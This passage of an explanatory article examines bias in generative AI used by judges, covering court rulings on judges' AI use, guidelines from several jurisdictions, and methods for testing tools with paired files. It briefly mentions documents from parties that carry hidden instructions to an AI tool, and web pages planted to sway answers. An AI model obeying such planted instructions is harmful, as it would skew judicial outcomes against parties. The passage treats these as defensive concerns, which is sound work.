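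| Invented figures | Judges working alone | Judges accepting one tool's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 960 other cases | 48 | 10 |
| Errors in the 40 cash cases | 10 | 40 |
| Cash-case errors against the tenant | 6 | 40 |
| Total errors in 1,000 cases | 58 | 50 |

The tool lowers the court's overall error rate from 5.8% to 5.0%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement. But it raises the chance of an unfavourable error for a tenant who paid in cash from 15% to 100%. Mazaraki and Honcharuk warn that evaluations often miss bias because they report average accuracy rather than accuracy for each group.

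Appeals are also less likely to reveal the problem. In the dispute behind the Quebec ruling, an arbitrator in another case had reached a different result on the same question. Such disagreement gives parties a reason to appeal and higher courts a reason to look closely. But forty matching decisions look like settled practice, and later judges may follow them. If the decisions are published, they can also enter the training data of the next model.

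The contrast is less sharp in practice. Judges share a legal education and often a social background, so their errors also tend to run in the same direction. Some judges would notice the cash payments and correct the tool's figure. If they did so in half the cases, 20 errors would remain, all against tenants. One advantage of a shared tool is that once somebody finds the fault, the court knows which files to reopen.

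### Rulings on decision-makers' own use of AI

Courts have dealt much more often with AI errors by lawyers and litigants than with their own. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports 284 Canadian judgments that note faulty use of AI, 37 of them in Quebec. Sheehan's April 2026 ruling was the first in Canada to address a decision-maker's use of AI, according to Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026).

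In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed a care home operator's claim against a public health body for about $1.2 million in back payments, on the ground that notice of the dispute had come too late. The only authorities the arbitrator cited were an article that nobody could find, and three court rulings and an arbitral decision that do not exist.

The health body argued that using AI is not one of the grounds on which a court can annul an award. Sheehan agreed, but held that the parties had chosen this arbitrator to decide their dispute, and that delegating the decision breached the procedure they had agreed on. No expert testified that the arbitrator had used AI, but Sheehan inferred it, on the balance of probabilities, from the false references. Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

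Sheehan added that not every award with wrong references or AI drafting should be set aside. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) reads the ruling as limited to cases where AI supplied the legal reasoning and the arbitrator did not effectively verify it. The ruling mentions training-data bias only in a list of AI's general risks. The claimants also argued that the arbitrator violated their right to be heard, but withdrew that argument at the hearing.

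In March 2026, La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited case law that did not exist. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions, but nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*. La Presse's report nevertheless added urgency to the Quebec courts' work on joint guidelines, which they issued that September. Under the guidelines, judges cannot blame an error on the AI tool, as The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) explains.

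In the Esquel robbery case, the evidence of AI use was a line the trial judge left in the judgment. It introduced a re-edited section as "ready to copy and paste" and appeared just above the judge's rejection of the defence's objections to the evidence. The appeal chamber noticed the line while checking those objections. In October 2025 it annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial. The chamber held that the judgment might appear well reasoned, but nobody could verify how that reasoning was produced.

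The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed this in March 2026 in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not the tools the judge used or the judge's deliberation, which is secret. The province's rules on AI bind judges, but breaking them does not by itself void a judgment. Voiding one requires concrete harm to a party or a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee. The court sent the case to a new panel to decide the defence's original appeal.

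In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court conditionally accepted a judge's use of generative AI, as Giammalva Bonfigli describes in *Copiar y pegar*.

None of these courts set a decision aside because of training-data bias. The Quebec annulment rested on invented citations, and the Esquel annulment, which no longer stands, rested on the unverifiable use of a chatbot. Courts in other countries may have annulled decisions for bias, but it would be similarly hard to prove everywhere. Anyone with a legal database can show that a cited case does not exist, but to show bias, a party would have to know which tool the judge used and what the judge asked it, then repeat the question with details changed. The Chubut ruling makes this harder, since judges there need not reveal what they consulted.

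Older disputes about risk scores dealt more directly with bias, and Mazaraki and Honcharuk use two of them as case studies. In State v. Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a program that uses a secret formula to estimate the risk of reoffending. Critics said the program could reinforce racial bias, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its statutory duty by using risk tests without checking that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Neither case involved generative AI, but Ewert won without having to prove that the tests were biased, so a challenge to a court's failure to check its chatbot might be easier to win than a challenge to one skewed decision.

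### Whether the bias is beyond repair

Mazaraki and Honcharuk argue that courts can't eliminate bias from AI tools but can keep it within limits, a milder claim than their title, which calls the bias "irreparable." Part of their argument is that tools trained on past judgments pick up the judges' own biases. Removing the biased judgments is not a simple fix, because someone would first have to decide which ones are biased.

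Mazaraki and Honcharuk accept the objection that human judges are biased too. They describe how the first figure mentioned in a case pulls later estimates towards it, how an accent can affect a witness's credibility, and how tiredness changes decisions. They take these points from earlier research and did not measure judges' bias themselves, so their article can't show whether a judge or a model is more biased.

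A tool is easier to test for bias than a judge. Court staff can give a model the same file a thousand times and change only the claimant's nationality, but a judge would soon notice the repetition. Researchers can study judges' past decisions, but the results are harder to interpret and the research may be illegal. Stolper describes a machine-learning project in which Michael Benesty analysed French asylum rulings and found that certain judges had rejected most of the applications before them. This could reflect bias or a difference in the cases they received. France responded by making it a crime to analyse or predict the behaviour of individual judges.

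Staff who test a tool will find only the biases they think to look for, and the vendor can change the model the day after the test. More importantly, the judge still makes the decision, so a court should compare a judge working alone with the same judge using the tool. If the judge and the tool are biased in the same direction, the tool may strengthen the judge's bias. If the judge accepts the tool's suggestions without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, the decision may reflect the tool's bias. But a tool could also make a judge less biased, for instance by pointing out a relevant law the judge had missed, one of the uses Mazaraki and Honcharuk recommend.

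How far a court can correct the bias also depends on the kind of bias. A court can measure regional bias against the correct law and greatly reduce it. Moral bias is the hardest to correct, because developers have no agreed neutral point to adjust the model towards. Judges have never been neutral in that sense either, but courts manage by spreading cases among judges who disagree and letting appeal panels debate the results. Much of that variety could disappear if every judge started from a draft written by the same tool.

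## Which uses of AI courts allow

Judges can avoid picking up an AI tool's bias directly by not consulting it, though the bias may still reach them through a clerk's memo or a party's submissions. The first practical choice is therefore whether to consult a tool at all. The judiciary of England and Wales began advising judges on this in December 2023, and other courts now do the same. The courts agree that a human must decide the case, but disagree about how much of the preparatory work a tool may do.

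### What the official texts permit and discourage

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises individual judges in England and Wales. The latest version dates from 31 October 2025, and EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces it in full. On 9 October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which guides senior judges and the court service on adopting and supervising AI tools.

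Ireland's guidelines come from a committee set up by the Chief Justice, according to Gazette.ie's *Guidelines set out AI ‘red flags’ for judges* (2025). On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts jointly signed *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The Council of Europe's guidelines, which CEPEJ adopted in December 2025, address both judges and the authorities that run courts.

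| | Uses allowed | Uses discouraged or forbidden | Advice on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (2025 guidance, 2026 statement) | Summaries, presentations, administration, reminders of law the judge would recognise | Research the judge cannot verify; legal analysis; deciding outcomes or displacing the judge's reasoning | Expect bias, correct it, consult the Equal Treatment Bench Book |
| Ireland (2025) | Speeches, routine and administrative tasks | Research the judge cannot verify; legal analysis | Convincing output may be biased |
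| Council of Europe (2025) | Summaries, indexes, case-law suggestions, routine orders | Deciding, legal reasoning, assessing evidence, novel interpretation | Regular audits, tests that change one detail, monitoring |
| Quebec (2026) | Language correction, chronologies, descriptive summaries, searches within a supplied document | Legal reasoning, analysing facts, judging credibility, drafting reasons | Judges should be able to recognise bias |

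Ireland's wording on research is almost the same as that of England and Wales. Under either text, a judge could ask a chatbot what unemployment insurance covers only if the judge could look up the answer independently. Looking it up would show an Irish judge if the chatbot had described American rules instead of Irish ones.

In the United States, judges have also advised one another. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) offers guidelines that represent the consensus of five judges and a professor in an American Bar Association working group. That consensus does not bind other judges. Five of the six published a new guide in August 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026).

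Practice varies even within a country. In a 2026 survey of Canadian courts, only three had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. Newfoundland and Labrador's Court of Appeal did not permit judges or clerks to use it. The Canadian Judicial Council updated its 2024 guidelines in October 2026 to help federal judges with AI tools and deepfakes, Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*.

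In August 2026, an Australian Federal Court judge complained of a "lack of uniformity" in what judges and tribunal members understand about AI and when to use it (Neilson, 2026, *‘Lack of uniformity’: Courts, tribunals have an AI consistency problem*). Queensland has one set of guidelines for most of its courts and its civil and administrative tribunal (reprinted in the legal journal Hearsay). Victoria's Supreme Court issued its own guidelines for judges in 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*).

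### The case for limited use

The judiciary of England and Wales sees no reason why generative AI could not be "a potentially useful secondary tool" if judges follow its guidance. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue, must check the accuracy of anything they rely on, and must always read the underlying documents. On this view, judges can treat a tool's answer as an unverified lead that may point them to the right statute, but they cite the statute itself.

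The guidance distinguishes material the judge would recognise as correct from new information the judge cannot verify. One reason is that the models' answers about the law are often "based heavily on US and historic law". An experienced employment judge who asks for the name of a half-remembered English case will probably notice if the tool supplies an American one, but a judge new to the field might not.

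This distinction works less well against misinformation bias. The guidance suggests treating AI as a way to get "non-definitive confirmation of something". Suppose a judge half-remembers a time limit that the legislature has since shortened. The judge and the model may both have learned the old rule from the same kind of text, so the model confirms the mistake. The guidance tells judges to check final material against authoritative legal sources, which would catch the error. But a judge who already feels sure is the most likely to skip that check.

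Supporters of limited use also argue that the tools improve judges' work. Sir Colin Birss, who issued the 2026 statement as lead judge for AI, says AI improves his own judgments, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. One use he has described is anonymisation. The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests changes to hide people's identities, which the judge can accept or reject (New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports the speech). The tool has no influence on who wins because the judgment is already written. It could miss a surname that is rare in its training data, but the judge can search the text for every name in the case.

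The position statement is stricter about products than the earlier guidance. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off, as Rose (2026) explains in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. AI may not determine outcomes or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. A steering group must assess legal, ethical and security issues before a new product or use goes ahead.

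Switching off web access keeps out the skew of an open web search and any pages planted to influence answers. But unless the tool can search a legal database or the judge supplies the relevant documents, its answers then depend on what the model learned in training. The setting therefore works better for summarizing a supplied file than for answering questions about the law.

The judiciary has piloted AI for summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and has examined how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. Error rates for each task would be valuable to other courts, because the case for limited use depends on checks that catch errors and take less time than the AI saves.

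CEPEJ would eventually let AI do more than either English text allows. It proposes that courts start by using AI for administrative tasks, then add routine orders and other drafting support, and only later have it suggest case law and produce structured summaries. In the last stage, a tool could propose drafts that incorporate relevant case law, but only in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. Under the proposal, courts should first pilot these uses in disputes such as small fixed-sum claims where all the evidence is documentary, and must be able to reverse each step.

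CEPEJ advises against using AI for novel questions of interpretation, recently changed legislation or review of whether a law is constitutional. It would limit AI to technical support in cases about fundamental rights, children, people who lack legal capacity or loss of liberty. These exclusions largely fit what is known about training data. A new statute has had little time to appear in the training data, and a novel question has no settled answer in it, so a model is likely to draw on older or foreign material instead.

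CEPEJ notes that the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. The Act allows these systems but subjects them to stringent requirements. It bans some other practices that justice systems might want to adopt, including the use of certain systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime.

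### Quebec's case for keeping AI out of judicial reasoning

The Quebec courts start from the principle that judging is an exclusively human act. They argue that a model has no judgment or conscience, is not accountable to anyone and cannot understand the human and social context of a case. They say the tools' workings are also largely opaque, which alone justifies caution. They had a practical reason too, since none of the four courts had an authorised, secure tool in place for its judges when they signed the text.

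The guidelines come close to a prohibition, although their wording is inconsistent. In their press release, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the courts describe the guidelines as recommendations. The guidelines list legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence and the drafting of reasons as uses the courts do "not recommend". But the next paragraph rules out any use that has the purpose or effect of determining the outcome, judging credibility, interpreting disputed facts or formulating reasons. The Canadian Press translates this as "it must not be used". A judge could therefore read the guidelines as either advising against or forbidding a request for a draft analysis, but is told not to make one in either case.

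The courts allow a judge to use a tool to correct or translate text the judge has written, but not a draft judgment. The tool may also arrange events the judge has already identified into a chronology, find information in a particular document, or summarise testimony. The summary must be strictly descriptive, which the courts define as restating who said or wrote what, and in what order. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible.

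In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law accessible, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but finds the distinction unworkable. He thinks it ignores AI's strength, pointing out inconsistencies. He also argues that it leaves judges little material to use with AI. Judges may not enter notes on a current case or legally protected information, and they must check documents from the parties for hidden instructions to the tool before entering them. The guidelines themselves state that very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

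The distinction also has a weakness that matters more for bias. A summary leaves things out, and choosing what to omit requires some view of what is relevant. Word choice matters too, as with the two tenants' excuses for late rent. The Quebec courts allow a judge to use such a summary as the starting point for the descriptive part of a text, if the judge verifies and revises all of it. This keeps the tool out of the legal analysis but lets it help draft the account on which that analysis depends.

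The courts address part of this by requiring the judge to check the summary against the recording, transcript or source document. The guidelines accept that the need for checking can cancel out apparent gains in efficiency. They also promise regular training. When in doubt, a judge should abstain from using AI, which Shniger regards as the outcome the guidelines were written to encourage.

Quebec's evidence is more favourable to AI than its guidelines. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), the court gave 22 volunteer judges access to nine specialised tools in its Microsoft system from December 2025 to March 2026. Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 16 thought AI was compatible with a judge's role under a clear framework, and 12 recommended wider deployment. The judges used the tools mostly to revise text, but about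 half also used them for legal research, and the quality of those answers varied.

The pilot provides modest evidence. The judges had volunteered, many had used AI before, and the court dropped its plan for a control group because it lacked the capacity to run one. The court tested each tool on only ten questions. For the four tools that answered from legal codes, staff scored whether the tool quoted the right article and how relevant and complete its answer was. Those criteria would not reveal a skew in how a tool described a witness. The pilot shows that these judges found supervised use manageable, but not that their checks caught biased answers.

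The dispute is largely about what checking can achieve. A ban gives up useful help for little protection if judges can review a tool's analysis as critically as a lawyer's argument. But reading the analysis first may pull a judge towards it, and checking each citation afterwards wouldn't undo that effect. Quebec's guidelines list this anchoring among the risks, and an optional self-assessment attached to them includes a question about whether the judge formed an independent analysis before consulting the tool.

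Quebec has the stronger argument on credibility and written reasons, because no outside source can show that an assessment of a witness is correct. Its argument is weaker on research, where a judge can read the statute or case that a tool finds. The joint guidelines cover only judges of the four courts, so Quebec's tribunal members need to consult their own institution's rules. For example, the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities* of the province's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, require the administrative judge who examined a case to decide it.

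### How far the advice on bias helps

The judiciary of England and Wales announced that the October 2025 update to its AI guidance expanded on the risk of bias in training data (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). In a four-sentence paragraph headed "Be aware of bias", it warns that AI output will "inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data", though the developer's corrections may reduce them. It tells judges to keep this in mind and correct for it, and refers them to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, the judiciary's guide to treating people fairly in court.

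The warning is sound but hard to act on. It applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a judge decide which ones to doubt. The bench book may help with a misread custom, but a judge wouldn't use it to check whether a time limit is out of date. The guidance gives no steps for finding a bias, such as asking the question again with the claimant's nationality changed, or for judging whether a correction is sufficient.

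Other parts of the guidance fill some of the gap by mentioning outdated and selective data, deliberate misinformation and a lean toward American material. They also list American spelling and unfamiliar foreign cases as signs that a litigant has used AI, and a judge could look for the same signs in the answers of the court's own tool. The guidance has nothing comparable on moral bias. Judges still need a procedure from another source, although they are more likely to read a short text, and a detailed procedure could soon become outdated.

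A post on the UK Human Rights Blog criticised a different passage, which tells judges that public chatbots remember every question and may use it to answer other people. After the post appeared, an expert sent the blog a response from the chatbot Claude saying the passage was inaccurate. The blog's author could not see how to check this claim without asking another chatbot, but the companies' published terms would have been a better source. The judiciary left the guidance in place when it issued the 2026 statement.

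The government has left the subject to judges. A minister was asked in November 2025 what the government was doing to ensure non-discriminatory judicial use of AI. The minister replied that the judiciary was independent and had issued its own guidance, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister also mentioned a data protection assessment of the judges' Copilot tool, but such assessments mainly concern what happens to personal information and would not normally test for an American default.

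CEPEJ gives the most specific advice on bias. It recommends regular audits and tests that change one detail, which a court can organise before and after it adopts a tool. A court that licenses a finished product cannot apply some of the other safeguards, such as balancing the training data, which only the developer can do. CEPEJ also mentions penalising a model during training if its prediction rates differ too much between groups. That suits software that predicts yes or no, but a summary of evidence has no prediction rate to compare. CEPEJ's advice to use only models that reveal their internal decision-making would, if read literally, exclude most of the commercial products that European courts use.

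The Irish text warns judges that convincing AI output may be biased, and the Quebec text lists bias among the risks judges should recognise. None of the four texts gives an individual judge a method for finding bias in a particular answer.

### Sorting tasks by effect and ease of checking

A judge can still combine the useful parts of these texts into a rule based on how much a biased answer could change the result of the case and how easily the judge can check the answer against something the tool did not produce.

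| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias could hardly change the result | Use the tool, then check. Examples: correcting spelling, suggesting names to remove from a finished judgment | Use it only where an unnoticed error would do no harm. Example: ideas for a speech |
| Bias could change the result | Use it only if the judge completes the check before relying on the answer. Examples: finding the section that sets a time limit, putting dated documents in order | Do not ask. Examples: rating a witness's credibility, weighing factors in a sentence, drafting reasons |

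An AI tool's answer is easy to check only if the check would reveal omissions as well as errors. By this standard, only some legal research is easy to check. A judge who asks which section sets the time limit for an appeal can check the answer by reading the current statute. But if the judge asks for the leading cases on unfair dismissal, looking up each case shows that it exists, not that the list is balanced. The judge would also need to search a legal database independently, and if there is no time for that, the task counts as hard to check.

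The same test applies to summaries. A judge can safely use a summary of a witness's evidence as a guide to a transcript the judge will read anyway. If the judge reads the summary instead of the transcript, the summary can change the result, and the judge has no way to notice an omission.

Shniger's example of inconsistencies falls between the categories. Suppose a tool compares an asylum seeker's two interviews and reports that the claimant first mentioned a "brother" and later a "cousin". The judge can easily confirm the difference by reading both passages. But some communities use one word for both relatives, and a tool trained mostly on English text may flag such differences more often for claimants from those communities. The judge can verify each reported inconsistency without noticing that the tool disadvantages some claimants. Quebec's guidelines would rule this use out. Where local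 guidance allows it, the judge should read both interviews and note any concerns before seeing the tool's list, and should let the claimant respond to anything on it that might count against the claim.

The rule can only narrow what a court's own guidance permits. It doesn't make an unapproved tool acceptable or allow a judge to enter confidential material. The stakes also depend on the case, so a translation error that hardly matters in a parking appeal could decide whether a parent keeps a child. If the judge is unsure of either answer, the task should go in the riskier category.

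In an immigration appeal, for example, the rule might allow a judge to ask an approved tool to put the documents in date order, then compare the list with the file to catch wrong dates and missing documents. The judge could also ask which provision governs late applications and then read it in the official version. But the judge should not ask whether the claimant's delay makes the account less believable, because there is no way to check the answer.

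## Testing a tool before a court adopts it

Judges check a tool's answers one case at a time, so they could miss a slight bias against tenants with foreign names that shows up only across many cases. Before adopting the tool, the court service that buys software for all the judges can test for such bias by running a large set of case files through the tool, changing one detail at a time, such as the tenant's name, and comparing the answers.

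### Stating the task and questioning the supplier

A task such as "summarising a tenant's statement in 200 words, with every reason for late payment" is specific enough to test, because testers can count the reasons the summary leaves out. "Helping judges with tenancy cases" is too vague. A good result on the summarising task applies only to that task, since a tool that summarises fairly may still pick one-sided case law.

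CEPEJ recommends that courts first identify what they need and consider conventional software before generative AI. If a court mainly needs to work out appeal deadlines, a calculator programmed with the local rules would be enough, and it has no training data that could bias its results.

If the court still wants generative AI, it should put written questions to the supplier.

| Question to the supplier | Why the answer matters |
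|---|---|
| Which model does the tool run on, and which version? | Test results apply only to the version that testers used |
| How much of the training text is this country's law? | The amount of text in the local language doesn't show this |
| Which legal sources does the tool search, and how soon does it drop repealed law? | Gaps and old rules in the collection will reappear in the answers |
| Who wrote and rated the post-training examples, and where? | Raters' opinions can influence the model's |
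| What instructions does the tool add to a judge's question? | An added instruction may correct a skew for some questions only |
| What are the error rates for different groups of people? | A good average can hide a bad result for one group |
| Will the supplier announce model changes and keep the old version running? | The court needs time to test the new one |

Many suppliers license their model from another company and won't know what data it was trained on. If they admit this, the court at least knows how much it must rely on its own testing. A claim that the developer has removed the bias is worth little without the test files and results to support it.

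### Building a local test set

The best test material is closed cases from the court's own archive, if data protection rules allow their use and identifying details are changed. Published judgments are easier to obtain, but the model's training data may have included them and their outcomes. A random sample will contain mostly ordinary cases, so the court should add cases of the kinds that training data probably covers badly, such as customary marriages or rent paid in cash. Lawyers should write down the correct answers before anyone runs the tool.

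*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark built mainly at Seoul National University, is a useful template. One person drafted statements about real judgments, some correct and some with a deliberate flaw. Three qualified lawyers then reviewed every item, and the team dropped those the lawyers could not agree on. A former judge checked that the instructions resembled what judges ask for. The finished benchmark has 1,414 yes-or-no items on summarising judgments, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and matching evidence to claims.

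The team ran 13 models on these items. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 0.93 out of 1 on items that tested for invented material, but only 0.53 on items that tested whether it noticed a missing fact, precedent or provision. A court that tests only for fake citations would therefore miss the model's weakness at noticing omissions, which matters more in a summary.

A local test set should also contain leading questions, because judges will sometimes ask them. *TriBench-Ko* presented some questions both neutrally and after a leading remark, such as a suggestion that the lower court's ruling was more persuasive. The models' average score on these items was 0.65.

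### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, testers give the tool the same file twice, with one detail changed, and compare the answers. Suppose a tenancy tribunal is considering a tool that reads a tenant's statement and reports whether it contains a good reason for late payment. The testers take 300 statements and make two versions of each, identical except for the name, which is common among long-settled families in one version and among recent migrants in the other. They run each version in a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and use the settings the judges would use.

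Each kind of detail needs its own precautions. Names also hint at age, class and religion, so testers should use a dozen or more for each group. To change a party's sex, they have to change pronouns and titles, and in many languages verb endings too, since a single leftover "he" can confuse the comparison. They can state ethnicity or origin in one short sentence and put a sentence of the same length in the other version.

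Dialect is the hardest detail to change because rewriting a statement in another dialect alters many words at once. If "I never had no money" becomes "I was temporarily short of funds", the second tenant also has a better excuse, because the shortage is now temporary. People who speak both dialects should confirm that the two versions report the same facts with the same certainty.

The testers then run each file again unchanged to measure how much the answers vary anyway. In this invented example, the answer differs in 27 of the 300 pairs (9%) when the name is changed, and in 12 (4%) when the file stays the same. Changing the name therefore seems to add about five percentage points to the tool's ordinary variation.

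The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number. Suppose 20 of the 27 went against the tenant with the migrant name and seven went the other way. If names had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A split of 14 to 13 would suggest that the tool was unreliable but not clearly biased.

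Testers should also break the results down by type of case. A tool might favour mothers in custody disputes and fathers in disputes over money, and the two effects could cancel out in the total.

When the tool's output is a summary, testers must first turn it into something they can count. They could ask assessors to mark which of the tenant's reasons appear in the summary and whether its wording expresses doubt, as "claimed" does. They could also black out the names, because assessors who knew which version they were reading could bias the results.

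A paired test detects only the effect of the detail that changes. The tool that overlooked cash payments in the earlier example would pass a test on names, because it makes the same error whatever the tenant is called. The court therefore also needs to measure accuracy separately for each group, using realistic files. A useless tool can also pass a paired test. A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model tested in *TriBench-Ko*, answered yes to every question, so changing a name or sex could not have altered its answers.

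### How many pairs a court needs

A court that tests 20 pairs and sees no change has learned little. If a tool's answer would change in 5% of all possible pairs, the chance of seeing no change in 20 pairs is still 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. In general, if the answer would change in a share *p* of all possible pairs, the chance of seeing no change in *n* pairs is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*.

A court that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one change must test enough pairs to bring the chance of seeing none down to 5% or less. If each pair has a 5% chance of showing a change, that takes log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4 pairs, which rounds up to 59.

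| True share of pairs that change | Chance that 20 pairs show none | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that each pair comes from a different case. Fifty-nine pairs of names in one tenant's file show how the tool handles that file but provide little evidence of how it handles the court's other work.

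These numbers are minimums. A single change could be ordinary variation, so the court would need several to establish a direction. If the tool has no lean, six changes will all go the same way only about 3% of the time, so six changes in the same direction are reasonable evidence of something systematic. If the true rate of change is 5%, the court will need 120 pairs to see six changes on average. Where the tool's answers also vary when the question stays the same, as in the tenants example, several hundred pairs is safer.

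The table also shows that if 300 different pairs produce no changes, the true rate is probably below 1%. A 1% rate would still affect 100 people a year in a court that decides 10,000 cases annually.

### What published tests have found

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in a legal setting. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 details that should not affect the sentence, including the defendant's sex, the victim's wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 versions of case facts. They told 16 models to act as a judge and pass sentence.

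At temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness, changing one detail changed the sentence in 7.5% of judgments for the most stable model and 58.8% for the least stable. Hu and colleagues note that models can answer identical prompts differently even at temperature 0, so some of these changes are ordinary variation. To look for bias, they checked whether sentences moved consistently in one direction.

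They made 96 such comparisons for each model and counted an effect as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong no more than 10% of the time. Even a perfectly fair model should therefore show about ten significant effects. Fourteen of the 15 models they ran at temperature 0 showed between 19 and 39. A court that tests many details also risks false alarms, so it should repeat the test on new files before rejecting a tool over a suspicious result.

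The fifteenth model had 12 detectable biases, which chance could explain, but it was also the least consistent. Less consistent models tended to have fewer detectable biases, probably because random variation hides bias. A court should not treat an inconsistent tool's lack of significant bias as a sign of fairness.

Many of the individual effects were small. GLM 4, a Chinese model, gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's, or roughly a month on a three-year term. Its sentences were about 7% longer when the prompt placed the same case in a high court instead of a primary one. More serious cases tend to go to higher courts, so the model may have learned to associate the court's rank with severity.

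The models' sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and are now old, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, so the percentages are weak evidence about the products a court would buy today. But Hu and colleagues found no sign that the newer or larger models in their sample were fairer, which is a reason to test an upgrade rather than assume that it helps.

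In a smaller Czech study, *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models what share of the children's time each parent in an invented divorce should have under Czech law. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. In each run, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heroin use, violence or secret debts. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and collected 2,494 usable answers.

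On average, all four models gave the parent with the problem more time when that parent was Eve. But the parents differed in more than their names, since Eve had taken the parental leave and earned slightly less than Adam. The same was true of Parent2 in the neutrally named pair, so subtracting the gap between the neutral parents from the gap between Adam and Eve gives a rough idea of how much the names added.

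| Model | Eve's share minus Adam's | Parent2's share minus Parent1's | Difference linked to the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 points | −1 point | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 points | 3 points | 0 points |

For Llama, then, the names may not explain any of the gap. The subtraction could also remove too much, because a model may guess from the parental leave that Parent2 is the mother. A cleaner design would also include families in which Adam took the leave. Harašta and colleagues present the results as preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance.

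Claude's large gap deserves some suspicion. When Eve had repeatedly injured Adam, the model gave her 68% of the children's time on average, but it gave Adam 27% when he had injured her, and either neutral parent about 30%. Claude may have favoured a violent mother this strongly, or the script may have recorded the other parent's share by mistake. Violence, control and relocation account for nearly all of Claude's average gap, and with heroin use it gave Eve less time than Adam, 5% against 19%. The researchers generally did not keep the models' full replies, so the 68% figure is hard to check. A court running its own test should save every reply so that it can check results like this one.

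*TriBench-Ko* comes closest to the work that courts give these tools. For 28 source items, it changed a party's sex, nationality or social status and asked the same question about both versions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65 on the items about sex, 0.90 on nationality and 1.00 on social status. These scores measure correct answers, so a low score could mean that the questions were hard rather than that the party's sex affected the answers.

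The published averages suggest that GPT-5.4's answer changed between versions in roughly 9% of pairs. It was right about both versions in 80.8% of pairs, and its average accuracy on single versions was 85.2%. The 4.4-point gap comes from pairs in which it got only one version right. Each of these counts as half correct in the average, so they make up about twice the gap. When the team repeated identical questions five times, GPT-5.4's answers agreed with each other 99.5% of the time, so ordinary variation probably explains little of the 9%. However, the repeated questions were different from the paired ones, and the figures don't show which groups the changes favoured.

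### When measures of fairness conflict

A court that compares groups must decide what should be equal. Suppose a tool flags applications that seem incomplete, so that staff can send them back. It processes 100 applications from people writing in a second language and 100 from people writing in their first.

| Invented figures | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that really are incomplete | 50 | 20 |
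| Incomplete applications flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Complete applications wrongly flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong flags as a share of complete applications | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 11% | 33% |
| Applications flagged | 45% | 24% |

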